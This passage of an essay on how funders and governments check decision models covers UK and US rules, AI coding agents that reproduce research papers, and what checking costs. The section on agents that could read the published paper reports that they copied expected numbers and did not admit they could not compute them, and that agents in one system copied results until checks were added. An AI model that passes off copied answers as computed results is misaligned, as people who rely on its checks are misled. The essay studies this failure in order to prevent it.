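Reviewers who sign a non-disclosure agreement can check a model more thoroughly, because they can question the modellers and look at evidence that nobody would put in a package. METR's study of Anthropic shows how much an outside team can learn from that kind of access. But the model's owner chooses the reviewers and may control what they say afterwards. Reviewers should therefore get the owner's agreement, before they start, that they can publish their verdict, even a negative one, and a list of what they were not allowed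 to see. Open Philanthropy used a less formal kind of confidential review in 2016, when Karnofsky wrote that it would share extra information with specific people it trusted to keep it confidential. That may improve a decision, but the public doesn't find out what those people thought.

Publishing a range in place of a confidential input lets everyone run the model. Suppose an AI company tells the training programme's funder, in confidence, that the graduates it hires stay for 4.2 years on average. If half of all graduates stay in the field for that long, a research-year costs 50,000 / (0.5 × 4.2), or about $23,800. The funder could publish a range of 3 to 5 years instead of the exact figure. Readers could then calculate a cost between $20,000 and about $33,300, which is below the $40,000 ceiling. A range of 2 to 6 years would protect the company better, but readers could no longer confirm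 that the grant passes, because the cost at two years is $50,000.

The funder has to make the published result less precise as well. If it publishes $23,810 with the formula and the other inputs, anyone can solve for the missing number and get 4.2. It could instead publish only the range of costs and ask a certifier to confirm that the secret value lies inside the published range.

### British rules: checks inside government

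The British government relies mainly on internal quality assurance. Its current system goes back to 2012, when the competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line collapsed. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) reports that errors in models contributed to the incorrect information given to bidders. After the collapse, Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, led a review of models across government.

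Departments gave Macpherson's team a list of just under 500 "business critical" models, meaning those that drive major decisions or could cause serious damage if wrong. The modellers or their colleagues had tested or reviewed every one, and professional auditors had examined about a third. Outsiders could scrutinise the outputs of about half, but only a small proportion of the models themselves were public. HM Treasury's report accepts some of this secrecy because planning models often deal with sensitive government business, and publishing a procurement model could weaken a department's position with bidders.

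Macpherson made eight recommendations, mostly about responsibility. Each model should have one senior owner who confirms that the checks were adequate and that users understand its limits. The official who answers to Parliament for a department's money should confirm in the annual report that the department has a proper system of checks. The wording about publication was much weaker, with this official told only that they "may wish to confirm" that an up-to-date list of important models is public. The review published its own list, and the Ministry of Defence's *Business critical models* records that the ministry released one for a second year.

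*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), which replaced a 2015 edition, gives the detailed guidance. It uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for advice that departments must either follow or explain why they haven't, and "may" for good ideas that are optional. Someone other than the analyst shall check all analysis. Departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, and may publish the models themselves.

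Departments can leave a model off the list for reasons such as national security, commercial interests or a policy still under development, or because people might change their behaviour if they knew about the model, as applicants might if they knew a formula. So even under the current edition, a department could announce an estimate like the £45 billion without releasing the calculation.

The UK government's internal requirements for its models are useful. Analysts should keep a log of assumptions that records who made each one, when and why, who approved it, and how much it affects the result. The tax authority, HMRC, has a small team that independently reviews a sample of its important models. The energy department trains checkers on a model with deliberate errors, which is a good way to test whether they can spot them. But internal checkers still miss errors. The Department for Education's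 checks failed to detect one in its school funding allocations for 2024–25. To its credit, the department then commissioned an outside review and published it.

### US rules: release to the public

American rules put more emphasis on letting outsiders reproduce results. Under the Information Quality Act, the White House budget office issued guidelines in 2002 that require federal agencies to review the quality of information before releasing it. If the information is "influential", meaning that it will clearly and substantially affect important public policies or private decisions, agencies must be open enough about data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the analysis. When privacy, trade secrets or other compelling interests prevent this, agencies must do especially rigorous robustness checks and disclose what they checked. In every case, they must name their data sources,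 methods and assumptions.

These guidelines are close to what AI strategy needs, because they require extra checks when material is kept secret, but their enforcement is weak. People affected by an error can ask the agency to correct it, but an appeals court ruled in 2006 that the act gave outsiders no legal right to accurate information. The Salt Institute, a trade group, had sued over federal claims about salt and blood pressure.

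President Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, is more explicit about models. It requires agencies to publish the models behind influential scientific information, including any source code, as far as is practicable and lawful. The Department of Justice's *New Executive Order on "Gold Standard Science"* explains that agencies must do this without waiting for a request. They can no longer withhold such a model as part of their internal deliberations unless the head of the agency approves in writing and notifies the White House science office.

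The order has broad exceptions. Agencies still protect classified material, personal data and confidential business information, and they do not have to release models that guide enforcement. The budget office can waive any requirement for good cause. For military, foreign and security matters, the head of the agency decides whether the order applies, which could exempt many government forecasts of advanced AI. The order also binds only the executive branch, so it would probably cover a Labor Department forecast of jobs lost to AI but does not cover the one by Senate staff.

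| Rule | Checks inside government | Release to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Macpherson review (2013) | Recommended for every business-critical model | Encouraged where possible |
| AQuA Book (2025) | Mandatory, by someone other than the analyst | List of models advisory, models optional |
| US guidelines (2002) | Mandatory review before release | Enough about influential results for outsiders to reproduce them, with exceptions |
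| US order (2025) | A process in each agency for alleged violations | Mandatory for models behind influential information, with exceptions |

The executive order adds an explicit demand for models' source code and limits withholding models on the grounds that they are deliberations. The 2002 guidelines already called for reproducible results, so the change for models is smaller than the "sea-change in national policy" that Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*.

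Critics object mainly to the order's enforcement. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter from the campaign group Stand Up for Science that argued the order would let political appointees decide what counts as good science. Some critics favour openness, including Brian Nosek, a psychologist who has spent years promoting reproducible research.

The order's text supports much of their complaint. In each agency, a senior appointee runs the process that judges alleged violations, and can have scientific information corrected. The order defines such appointees as people from outside the career civil service, chosen by the president or senior officials. They may consult scientific experts when they set up the process, but need not. They can refer employees for discipline only if the employees also broke other agency rules, and the order tells agencies to protect dissenting views. Still, an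 appointee who dislikes a result could use a small reproducibility failure to justify "correcting" it. Having independent scientists judge violations would avoid this danger without changing the duty to publish models.

A second risk is that officials will discount good evidence because it is confidential. In January 2021 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule that gave more weight to some studies if their data were public, and health researchers protested that it would sideline work based on private medical records. A court threw the rule out within weeks. The 2025 order contains no such rule, but it lists data transparency among the factors officials should consider when judging the quality of evidence. An official could therefore give less weight to a study like METR's, which depended on access to a company's private records.

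## Checks run by AI agents

Checking a model, whether public or confidential, requires someone to open its files and run them, and few funders or forecasters have staff to spare for that. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can open files, run commands and act on the results, can now do much of this work. It reads the README to find which program to start. It fixes setup problems, for example by installing a missing add-on or changing a file path that existed only on the author's computer. Then it runs the code and compares the output with the reported numbers.

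### Running the author's files

Until recently, AI agents were bad at judging whether a paper's findings reproduce. In *REPRO-BENCH*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents 112 social science papers with their reproduction packages and asked them to score each paper from 1 (the major findings do not reproduce) to 4 (they reproduce fully). The correct scores came from reports by human checkers. The best existing agent scored 21.4% of the papers correctly, and one the researchers built scored 36.6% correctly. Random guessing would give 25%. Since the correct score was 4 for 48 of the papers, an agent that always answered 4 would have been right 43% of the time, more often than either agent.

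*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer coding agents on 221 tasks from 54 papers. A typical task was to report one coefficient from a table or the largest effect in a figure. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, solved 93.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, solved 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78.0% of the papers, and Codex did so for 35.8%. Part of the gap came from packages that did not run as supplied. Claude Code repaired all of them, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks, even though its prompt included extra advice on repairs.

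These high scores come from an easy version of the job. The researchers first ran every package three times by hand and kept only results that matched the paper each time, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data were missing. No package in the benchmark runs without errors but returns a wrong number, which is the case an auditor most needs to catch. The researchers also dropped any result that changed between runs, such as one that came out as 2.32, 2.34 and 2.38. Results from a Monte Carlo model without a saved seed vary in the same way, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would accept $31,902 as a match for $31,700. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested, and current agents would probably score higher.

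In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an agent on 384 studies drawn from three leading political science journals and published between 2010 and 2025, without first selecting the reproducible ones. The language model only chooses which step to try next. Fixed code does all the calculations, rounds each coefficient to the number of decimals printed in the paper and checks for an exact match. The same files and system version therefore always give the same numbers.

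Of the studies, 109 had no package and another 24 used restricted data. The system reproduced every coefficient in the main regression tables for 237 of the remaining 251 studies (94.4%). Ten of the 237 had coding errors that the system repaired, and counting those as failures would lower the rate to 90.4%. An agent's report should list every repair, as the American Economic Association's checkers do, because a repair can change the calculation. The check left out standard errors, figures and simulation results, so it would have skipped most of what an AI forecast reports.

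Missing packages and restricted data account for 133 of the 147 studies that were not fully reproducible. An agent can't recompute a grant estimate that the funder never released, though it can fix a file path.

### When the agent can read the published answer

On the ten impossible tasks, the right response was "No Data". Alizadeh and colleagues first gave two agents only the data and code, and both answered correctly every time, although the sample questions had told them that "No Data" was an available answer. When the researchers repeated the test with the published paper in the folder, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% (11 wrong answers in 30 attempts) and Codex's fell to 90.0%. The agents tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they could not compute it.

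The overall score doesn't show this. With the paper available, Claude Code's accuracy on all 221 tasks rose slightly, to 94.5%, and its accuracy excluding the impossible tasks rose from about 93% to 96%. Some of that gain may also come from copying, because the published number was always the right answer on the remaining tasks, and the benchmark scores copied and computed numbers the same way.

The wording of the request may also matter. In a further test, the agents could again read the paper, but the prompt told them to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper. Codex's accuracy on the impossible tasks was 60.0%, compared with 90.0% in the earlier test with access to the paper. Claude Code's was 70.0%, compared with 63.3%. The new prompt seems to have made Codex less accurate and made no clear difference to Claude Code, though neither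 result is precise because there were only ten impossible tasks.

Removing the paper from the folder may not be enough, because an agent may recognise a study from its title or authors. On an older benchmark, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% when they could see those details. After the researchers removed the details, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. The forecast in AI 2027 is much more famous than most social science papers, so an agent checking it may already know the published dates from its training data.

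### Rebuilding without the code

Agents can also try to rebuild a paper's analysis independently. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had found fully reproducible. A language model described each paper's methods without the results and blanked the numbers in its tables. Other agents received the description, the blanked tables and the data, but not the paper or its code, and wrote new programs to fill in the tables.

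The best combination, GPT-5.4 running in the open-source tool OpenCode, produced 86% of the coefficients. Of those, 91% had the same sign as the original, where always guessing "positive" would have matched 68%, and just over 80% fell within 1.96 standard errors of the original value. But no agent averaged an A, the grade for a number within 2% of the original, on more than about a fifth of the papers. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a single study, where agents recovered the qualitative conclusions but matched the exact estimates only when they had the code.

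A single rebuild by an agent is weak evidence against a model. When Claude Code and Codex each rebuilt 20 of the papers three times, 25% to 32% of paired estimates from the same agent differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. It makes sense to run several rebuilds and look at the spread of their estimates.

The failures can be informative, since the largest share of them came from papers with incomplete descriptions of their methods. A language model assigned the causes of failure, and human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked, so that share is rough. One paper did not specify which code in the data stood for the Democrats. Claude Code used 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly used 200. If several agents had rebuilt the AI 2027 model, they would probably have interpolated AI's effect on research speed in different ways, and the spread in the resulting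 dates would have pointed to the missing formula.

### Reanalysis and robustness

In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one claim from each of 180 studies, and had it write its own analysis of each claim five times. It produced a usable estimate for 169 studies, reaching the original conclusion in 80% of them and coming within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 24%. People had also reanalysed the data for 82 of the studies.

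| Agreement with the original study | Agent | Human reanalysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

The human reanalysts were free to choose methods that differed from the original, so these figures don't show that the agent was more accurate. The agent's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones and only 0.11 with those from the human reanalyses. A reanalysis that stays close to the published result is a weak test of whether that result depends on the author's choices.

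It isn't clear that reading the paper caused this. When the agent saw only the abstract, it came within 0.05 of the original effect in 22% of studies, almost as often as with the full paper. Telling the agent to expect or doubt the claim changed the rate by only four percentage points. The result differs from Codex's on the impossible tasks, perhaps because this agent always had data to analyse and its instructions forbade copying reported statistics.

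*AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, October 2026) tested the newest models of any of these studies. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own code to try to reproduce 2,190 separate claims in 20 papers based on a US cancer registry. It reproduced 77.4% of them to within 5%. Unavailable or revised data explained about 60% of the failures, and the agent's own mistakes explained about 11%. The agent had the papers, so it could see the numbers it was supposed to reach.

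Liu and colleagues then used several AI models as agents to look for analytical choices that could overturn the 579 findings that had reproduced in full. The agents proposed alternatives, reran the analyses and flagged 55 findings (9.5%). A co-author with medical expertise examined ten of the flagged cases and found that nine did not show that a reasonable alternative would change the conclusion, while one needed further study. In one of the nine, an agent had replaced the registry's definition of bone cancer with a broader set of codes. This added 3,974 records and reversed a finding, but the co-author thought the original definition was probably better.

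The agents saved the expert some work by cutting the list to review from 579 findings to 55. But nobody reported a similar review of the other 524, so the share of real problems that the agents missed is unknown.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, reached a harsher conclusion about ten papers from a management journal. Their agents listed the choices open to each paper's authors, ruled out the invalid ones and ran 1,755 combinations of the rest. The published effect usually kept its direction, but the share of combinations in which it also stayed statistically significant ranged from none to 78%, depending on the paper and the outcome. These results depend heavily on which choices the agents accepted as valid. In three papers they rejected the authors' main choice, and an expert might overrule the agents, as the medical reviewer did in the cancer study.

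### Setting up an automated check

The easiest precaution is to hide the expected answer from the reviewing agent, though it is also easy to get wrong. In the training programme's package, $31,700 appears in the summary file, the README's table of tolerances and the change log. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a review in which the blinding failed because the prompt withheld the figures but told the agent to consult two files that contained them. The agent still found six substantive problems that had been missed in six earlier rounds, where the reviewers were told the claimed result. This was one uncontrolled trial, and a seventh ordinary round might also have found new problems.

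Hiding the paper can make an agent more likely to fail, because the text can help it work out how to run a badly documented package. Codex failed on 12.2% of tasks with the paper and 17.8% without it. The checker can get the benefits of both hiding and showing the paper by running the code without it, saving the output, and only then giving the agent the text. A short program should make the final comparison, using the published tolerances.

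Telling agents not to look at the results is not enough. Kohler and colleagues found that agents in early versions of their system often copied the results when they had access to them. They now scan the record of every file an agent opened and search the agent's code for results typed in as numbers. The code search would also catch an agent that replaced the funder's formula for research-years with the number 80.

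Requests to an agent should be neutral. "Report what this code produces" is safer than "confirm that the mean is $31,700". If a step is essential, the system should stop the agent from continuing until it has done that step. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 research agents. All eight that faced enforced checks recomputed their main numbers from saved inputs, compared with one of the other eight. But the checks did not help them notice a faulty data entry. Only one of the 16 agents chose a material that passed the researchers' audit, and it did so because it had never looked at that entry.

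### When the same system writes and checks the model

A language model that helped write a forecast may repeat its own mistakes when checking it. Gao and Xiao measured how alike such systems are by giving 150 Claude agents the same stock market data and six questions. One question was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Of 35 OpenAI agents given the same task, 34 counted shares, so a panel of only those agents would have looked almost unanimous.

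All 150 Claude agents also fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of human teams in an earlier study of similar questions measured relative changes. The instructions may have encouraged the trend line, but agreement among the agents is still a poor reason to trust it.

Written reviews by other agents left the spread of answers almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, most of those using dollars switched to shares and vice versa, with no analytical reason for either switch.

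A separate checking agent can still help. In Gao and Xiao's study of the ten papers, no agent checked its own work, and the reviewing agents were the first to catch an invalid procedure labelled as a randomisation test. Using another company's model as the checker should reduce the overlap further. Liu and colleagues did not fully separate the roles, since GPT-5.6 Sol both wrote about half of the independent reports and judged whether the reports contradicted the published papers.

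The owner of a strategy model can measure how well a checker works by planting faults, as the British energy department does when it trains people. The owner could delete the survey file, or change the program so that it no longer matches the README, and see whether the agent reports the problem. The check also needs an archive, because an agent may act differently next time. *KAPPA* (2026), for example, describes a system for checking proofs in statistics papers. The system's archived records let anyone regenerate its verdicts without a language model. Such archives are still uncommon. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

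### Models built on judgement

The reproduction studies above used papers that analyse data. Most AI strategy models have simpler code and weaker inputs than those papers, so agents can do some parts of the check well and others hardly at all. The table applies this to the training programme.

| Check | What an agent can do | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Run the package and return the mean, median and percentiles | Whether a repair changed the calculation |
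| Independent rebuild | Write the model from the README and table of inputs, and list every gap | Which meaning the author intended |
| Code against text | Notice that the text divides by expected research-years while the program averages the ratios | Which average suits the decision |
| Source of a range | Open the survey and recompute "0.2 to 0.8" | Whether earlier graduates resemble the new ones |
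| Judgement | Confirm that the entry has a name, a date and reasons | Whether the guess is any good |

Agents could also run the tests that exposed the problems in AI 2027, such as setting the starting time horizon to 15 nanoseconds and backcasting, but someone has to request these tests or include them in the routine checks.

Plausible inputs are the hardest for an agent to check. If the share who stay is only an analyst's guess of 0.5, an agent can search for studies of similar programmes. If it finds none and replies that 0.5 seems reasonable, the funder has a second guess, possibly based on the same articles the analyst read. The problem is clearer with the Senate staff's job ratings, because GPT-4.1 produced them. Asking it to check its own 15,638 ratings would mostly measure whether it gives the same answers again.

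Agents also give consistent verdicts more easily than correct ones. In *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation*, Amougou Mbida and Angermeir (2026) had an agent judge five replication packages against 31 criteria, such as whether the README gives exact commands. Its verdicts were 91.4% consistent across runs but agreed with the researchers' own assessments only 75.4% of the time.

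Some experimental evidence supports keeping a person in charge. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which checked social science papers with no AI, with AI assistance or with AI in the lead. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, but no better than teams without AI. The trial used tools like ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to the coding agents in the later studies. The person in charge would also need access to the source when a forecast depends on a private estimate or on METR's unpublished evidence from Anthropic, and a better agent can't supply that access.

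## What checking costs and when it is worth it

Whether a person or an AI agent checks a model, the author has to prepare the files, the checker has to work through them, the decision has to wait, and somebody has to keep the package running as software ages. Most published figures cover only the checker's work. To compare days with fees, we assume that a day of skilled work costs $800, including overheads.

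### The price of a rerun

The lab that checks packages for the American Economic Association (AEA) handles about 400 articles a year. According to the AEA Data Editor, 201 undergraduates have worked there, and each needed about 20 hours of training. That comes to nearly an hour of training for each of the lab's 4,470 reports. The data editor doesn't say how many hours or how much money a report takes. The Association's budget would understate the cost because Cornell contributes tuition waivers and all the computing time.

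The World Bank has run similar checks on its own research since 2023. Jones (2024), in *Introducing Reproducible Research Standards at the World Bank*, reports that three full-time staff managed the checks and that authors submitted 155 packages in the first year. If the staff had done nothing else, each package would have taken a little over four working days and cost about $3,400. They also trained colleagues and built software tools, so the actual time and cost per package were probably lower.

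Most of the work goes into fixing packages. Only 17% of those first packages reproduced the results exactly as submitted, and 77% needed substantive changes, often because the output came from a different version of the paper or because somebody had done a step by hand in Excel. The World Bank's *A Milestone for Open Science*, written after the 500th package, reports an average of more than two rounds of revision. Computing time is usually short, with 73% of the packages running in under an hour.

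For research on confidential French data, CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* lists a fee of €500 to the certifier, cascad. Use of the secure environment is free for a project's first certificate and costs €2,000 for each later one. These prices are not the full cost of checking, and public bodies and foundations helped to set up cascad.

### The price of a full critique

The Institute for Replication's teams worked on each article for an average of 13 active days, including robustness tests, with a standard deviation of 24. About half took 5 to 20 days, most of the others took 25 to 85, and about 8% took more than 100, usually because the team had found a major error and had to debate it with the authors.

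These figures, all from *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, are inconsistent. The teams with more than 100 days would alone add at least eight days to the average, and including the other teams would raise it above 15. The reported average may leave out the longest cases. It is also hard to convert into money, because an active day can mean one hour of work or ten, and a team can have one member or seven. One person working 13 full days would cost $10,400.

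Funders have paid less than that. Klemin (2025) reports in *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust* that Open Philanthropy hired the institute in 2022 to examine the research behind several possible grants. At the time, the institute paid researchers $5,000 per study to look for coding errors, try other modelling assumptions and, where possible, test the result on other data. Researchers may accept a low fee for the experience or contacts, which many participants in the institute's events gave as reasons for joining.

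AI Futures Project paid titotal and Johnson bounties of $500 each, which was a bargain. At $800 a day, $500 buys five hours of work, and titotal's critique must have taken far longer. But a bounty works only if capable people already want to check the model, and it pays nothing to those who check carefully and find no mistakes.

### What agents save

Thareja, Ruth and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce published work in computer networking, molecular dynamics and genomics. The model's fees were about $8, $10 and $16. The researchers also spent about 12, 6 and 10 hours of their time, worth $600 to $1,200 per case, so the fees were less than 2% of the total cost of each case.

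They estimate that the same work would have taken 70, 25 and 60 hours by hand. They based these estimates on their memory of similar projects and ran no comparison, so they treat the saving as a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of the reproductions were incomplete. In the genomics case, data were missing, and a biologist had to tell the agent which scripts to run and in what order.

An independent rebuild can require more computing. Kohler and colleagues found that their most accurate agent was also the slowest and most expensive. A cheap rebuild may therefore fail only because the checker spent too little on it.

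In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose to automate the whole process for $10 million over three years. Their agents would rerun the analyses in 15,000 papers, look for coding errors and test robustness, at about $670 per paper including development. This estimate comes from a budget for a proposed system, so it is weaker evidence than the other figures.

| Source of the figure | What the check covers | Reported cost |
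|---|---|---|
| American Economic Association | Rerun | 20 hours' training per student; no cost per report |
| World Bank | Rerun | Three staff for 155 packages |
| cascad and CASD | Rerun | €500 to €2,500 |
| Thareja and colleagues | Rerun or reconstruction, and whether the conclusions hold | $8–16 in fees, plus 6–12 hours |
| Institute for Replication | Full critique | 13 active days on average |
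| Open Philanthropy | Full critique | $5,000 per study |
| AI Futures Project | Whatever the critic chose to examine | $500 per bounty |
| Brodeur and Barbarioli | Rerun, coding errors and robustness | $670 per paper (proposed) |

### Preparation, delay and upkeep

The time and money that authors spend are the least documented. Jones warns that bringing a finished project up to standard takes a lot of work, so it is easier to keep the files in order from the start. The training programme's package might take a day or two. The deworming model took at least 1.5 person-years, or more than $260,000, though that also covered a rewritten model and a web page. The World Bank finds that packages from authors who have been through the process before are faster to check.

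Reruns cause only short delays. The World Bank's team typically takes up to ten business days, not counting the author's corrections, and CASD quotes 15 to 30 days. A full critique takes much longer and can arrive too late to inform a funder's decision. Of the teams at the Institute for Replication's first two events, 85% had finished a report within a year, and the institute may then wait months for the original authors to respond.

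None of these organisations reports a yearly cost for upkeep, but software packages stop working over time. Alizadeh and colleagues list incompatible software versions and obsolete functions among the faults their agents encountered. Thareja and colleagues advise authors to use a container or a lock file, which records the exact version of every package. That should keep the cost of upkeep low for an archived model. A model that its owner keeps revising costs more because each new version needs its own check.

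### A rule for deciding

A check is worth buying if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model contains an error that would change the decision, and *r* the chance that the check finds the error in time. *L* is the loss that the funder avoids by correcting it, and *C* is the full cost of the check, including delay. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the expected total is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* + *C*. The check lowers the total when

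*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose *p* is 5% and *r* is 60%. If *L* is $2 million, a check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000,000 = $60,000, which would pay for a thorough critique. If *L* is $40,000, a check is worth up to $1,200, which would pay for a day and a half of skilled work.

*L* is usually much smaller than the sum the funder is spending. Suppose a research-year from the $2 million training programme really costs $50,000, and the funder could buy one elsewhere for $40,000. The funder then gets 40 research-years instead of 50, so the mistake loses ten research-years, worth $400,000. With the same *p* and *r*, a check is worth $12,000.

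If a critique costs $5,000 and would catch 60% of decisive errors, it is worth paying for whenever *p*, the chance of such an error, exceeds 5,000 / (0.6 × 400,000), or about 2%. The funder only has to judge whether *p* is above 2%, not estimate it exactly.

*r* depends on whether people act on the result as well as on whether the check finds the error. In Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication*, Stuart Buck gives the example of a famous 1975 psychology paper that a much larger study failed to confirm in 2021. Four years later, scholars had cited the newer study 42 times in total but were still citing the original about 200 times a year. A funder can avoid this by deciding before the check which results would stop the grant.

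The rule leaves out false alarms. A checker can be wrong, as titotal was about the undisclosed ranges, and dropping a good grant because of a checker's mistake is also a loss. The rule also seems to ignore the benefit of a clean result. A reader of Buck's exchange objected that confirming an influential study is valuable too. That is true for a funder that would otherwise have hedged, for example by giving an unchecked programme only half the money, because a clean result changes its decision. The funder should count that benefit.

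### Why the rate of coding errors is not *p*

The share of articles with coding errors in the 2026 audit, 24%, is too high a value for *p* because many of those errors did not affect the article's conclusion. Authors and checkers eventually agreed that the errors existed, but sometimes disagreed about whether the errors mattered.

In *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), the think tank Institute for Progress uses 110 reports by the Institute for Replication to estimate that about 11% of papers are unreliable. About 3.5% of the reports overturned the original paper's conclusions, and a further 16.5% left them much weaker. The estimate counts half of the weakened papers as unreliable.

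An error matters to a funder only if it changes the decision, so even 11% is not *p*. In the training example, the same coding error could reverse a decision made with a $40,000 ceiling but leave one made with a $100,000 ceiling unchanged, because the mean cost of $31,700 would have to rise by 26% to cross the first ceiling and more than triple to cross the second.

*p* can also be higher than the journals' figures suggest, because most of the audited articles had passed a check before publication and few AI strategy models have. An outdated input can reverse a decision even when the code has no errors. A funder could estimate its own *p* by fully checking a random sample of past models and counting the decisions it would have made differently.

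### What publication adds

The rule covers one decision, but people can use a published model for many. The World Bank reports that nearly 20,000 users have downloaded a package from its repository, and that demand is highest for widely used products such as its governance indicators. Vilhuber points to papers that tested new statistical methods on other economists' published data. One, by Jonathan Roth, left out 43 papers because the data for their main graph were not available.

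The possibility of a check may also improve work that nobody ends up checking. Jordan Dworkin, who manages grants for research on science, told Klemin that a researcher who keeps their files private can run ten versions of an analysis and publish the most favourable one. A 50% chance that someone will test the result makes doing this much less attractive.

These benefits depend on how many people use the model. IFP compares repeating a biomedical study with spending the same money on new research. It finds that repeating a typical paper is worth only 0.16 times as much, while repeating a very influential one that specialists doubt is worth nearly eight times as much. IFP measures influence by citations, which are a poor measure for a grant spreadsheet, but the same principle applies. A formula that a funder applies to every applicant, or a forecast that several governments quote, deserves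 more checking than a calculation someone will use once.

### A standard in three levels

The table below sets out a proposed standard, based on these costs and the rule, that requires more work as the stakes rise. Each level includes the work of the levels above it.

| Level | What it requires | Days of work | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | A dated, fixed file with the formulas and a source for every input | 0.25–2 | $200–1,600 |
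| Rerun | An independent rerun and a sensitivity analysis | 3.25–11 | $2,600–8,800 |
| Rebuild | An independent rebuild, a review of the inputs, and predictions that someone scores later | 21.25–66 | $17,000–52,800 |

The rerun level adds one or two days for the author to write instructions, one to four for the rerun, and one to three for the sensitivity analysis. The World Bank's experience supports four days as an upper limit for an ordinary package. An agent could shorten the rerun of a simple model to a few hours, but a person would still have to review its repairs.

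The rebuild level adds 10 to 30 days for writing the model from scratch, 5 to 15 for reviewing the inputs, and 3 to 10 for scoring and upkeep in later years. The closest measured figure for the rebuild is the Institute for Replication's 13 active days, but its teams had the original code. The ranges for inputs and scoring are guesses, so a funder that tries the standard should record the actual days spent.

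A funder should move up a level only if catching more errors justifies the extra cost. Suppose *p* is 5%, and the record, rerun and rebuild levels catch 15%, 35% and 60% of decisive errors. These rates are invented. Moving from a record to a rerun is then worth 0.05 × 0.20 × *L*, or 1% of *L*, and costs an extra $2,400 to $7,200. It pays once *L* exceeds $240,000 at the low end of that cost range, or $720,000 at the high end. Moving from a rerun to a rebuild is worth 1.25% of *L* and costs an extra $14,400 to $44,000, so the corresponding thresholds are about $1.2 million and $3.5 million.

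As a rule of thumb, every model that informs a decision should have a record. A possible loss of $500,000 justifies rerunning the model, and a possible loss of $2 million justifies rebuilding it.

### Three trials of the standard

Suppose a funder is considering an $80,000 grant, and a wrong decision would waste $40,000. If the model has a 5% chance of containing a decisive error, and keeping a record catches 15% of such errors, the record is worth 0.05 × 0.15 × $40,000 = $300. That covers the two hours needed to date the spreadsheet, list the sources and save a copy. A rerun would add $400 of value but cost at least $2,400, so it isn't worth doing.

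The answer changes if the funder uses the same spreadsheet template for 25 such grants a year and one fault in it would misdirect them all. *L* is then $1 million, and a rerun is worth $10,000. The funder should pay for one good check of the template and keep only a record for each grant.

**A public forecast.** The AI Futures Model has no single *L* because many people use it for different decisions. Suppose one funder moves $20 million towards projects that make sense only if powerful AI arrives soon, and a faulty date makes that money 10% less useful. *L* is then $2 million, and moving from a rerun to a rebuild is worth $25,000, which is within the range of its extra cost. If a second funder relies on the forecast to the same extent, the value doubles to $50,000, which is above that range. The bugs in the AI 2027 model suggest that 5% is too low for *p*. If *p* is 20%, the rebuild is worth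 $100,000 to the first funder alone.

Frequent revisions are the main difficulty. Rebuilding the model for each of three updates a year could cost almost $160,000, a heavy burden for a small group funded by donations. Rebuilding it once a year and rerunning it for the other two updates would cost at most about $70,000.

The British estimate of £45 billion a year in savings easily justifies a rebuild. If the estimate led the government to misdirect 0.1% of that sum, the loss would be £45 million, and moving from a rerun to a rebuild would be worth about £560,000. Reviewers of the inputs would have started with the assumption that technology can automate every routine task.

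A large project can still be worth rerunning. Huryol and Reyes Retana (2025) checked the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, whose code takes about five hours to run, and reproduced every exhibit. Scoring a forecast of the British government's digital spending is harder, because the government can't produce yearly figures for it. Officials could instead predict something they can observe, such as the staff hours one named service will need in two years.

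### Who should pay

The existing checks depend on funding from a few institutions. The American Economic Association pays students to check its papers, but its Data Editor expects cuts to that budget. The budget also can't support similar work at less prominent journals. At the World Bank, the chief economist's office pays for the checks, so authors get them free. Free checks encourage authors to take part, but they depend on the budget being renewed.

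The funder should pay to check a model used in a grant application, because it bears the loss if the model is wrong. Charging applicants would favour richer ones. The department should pay to check a government estimate, but an outside body such as the National Audit Office should choose the checker so that the department can't pick someone lenient.

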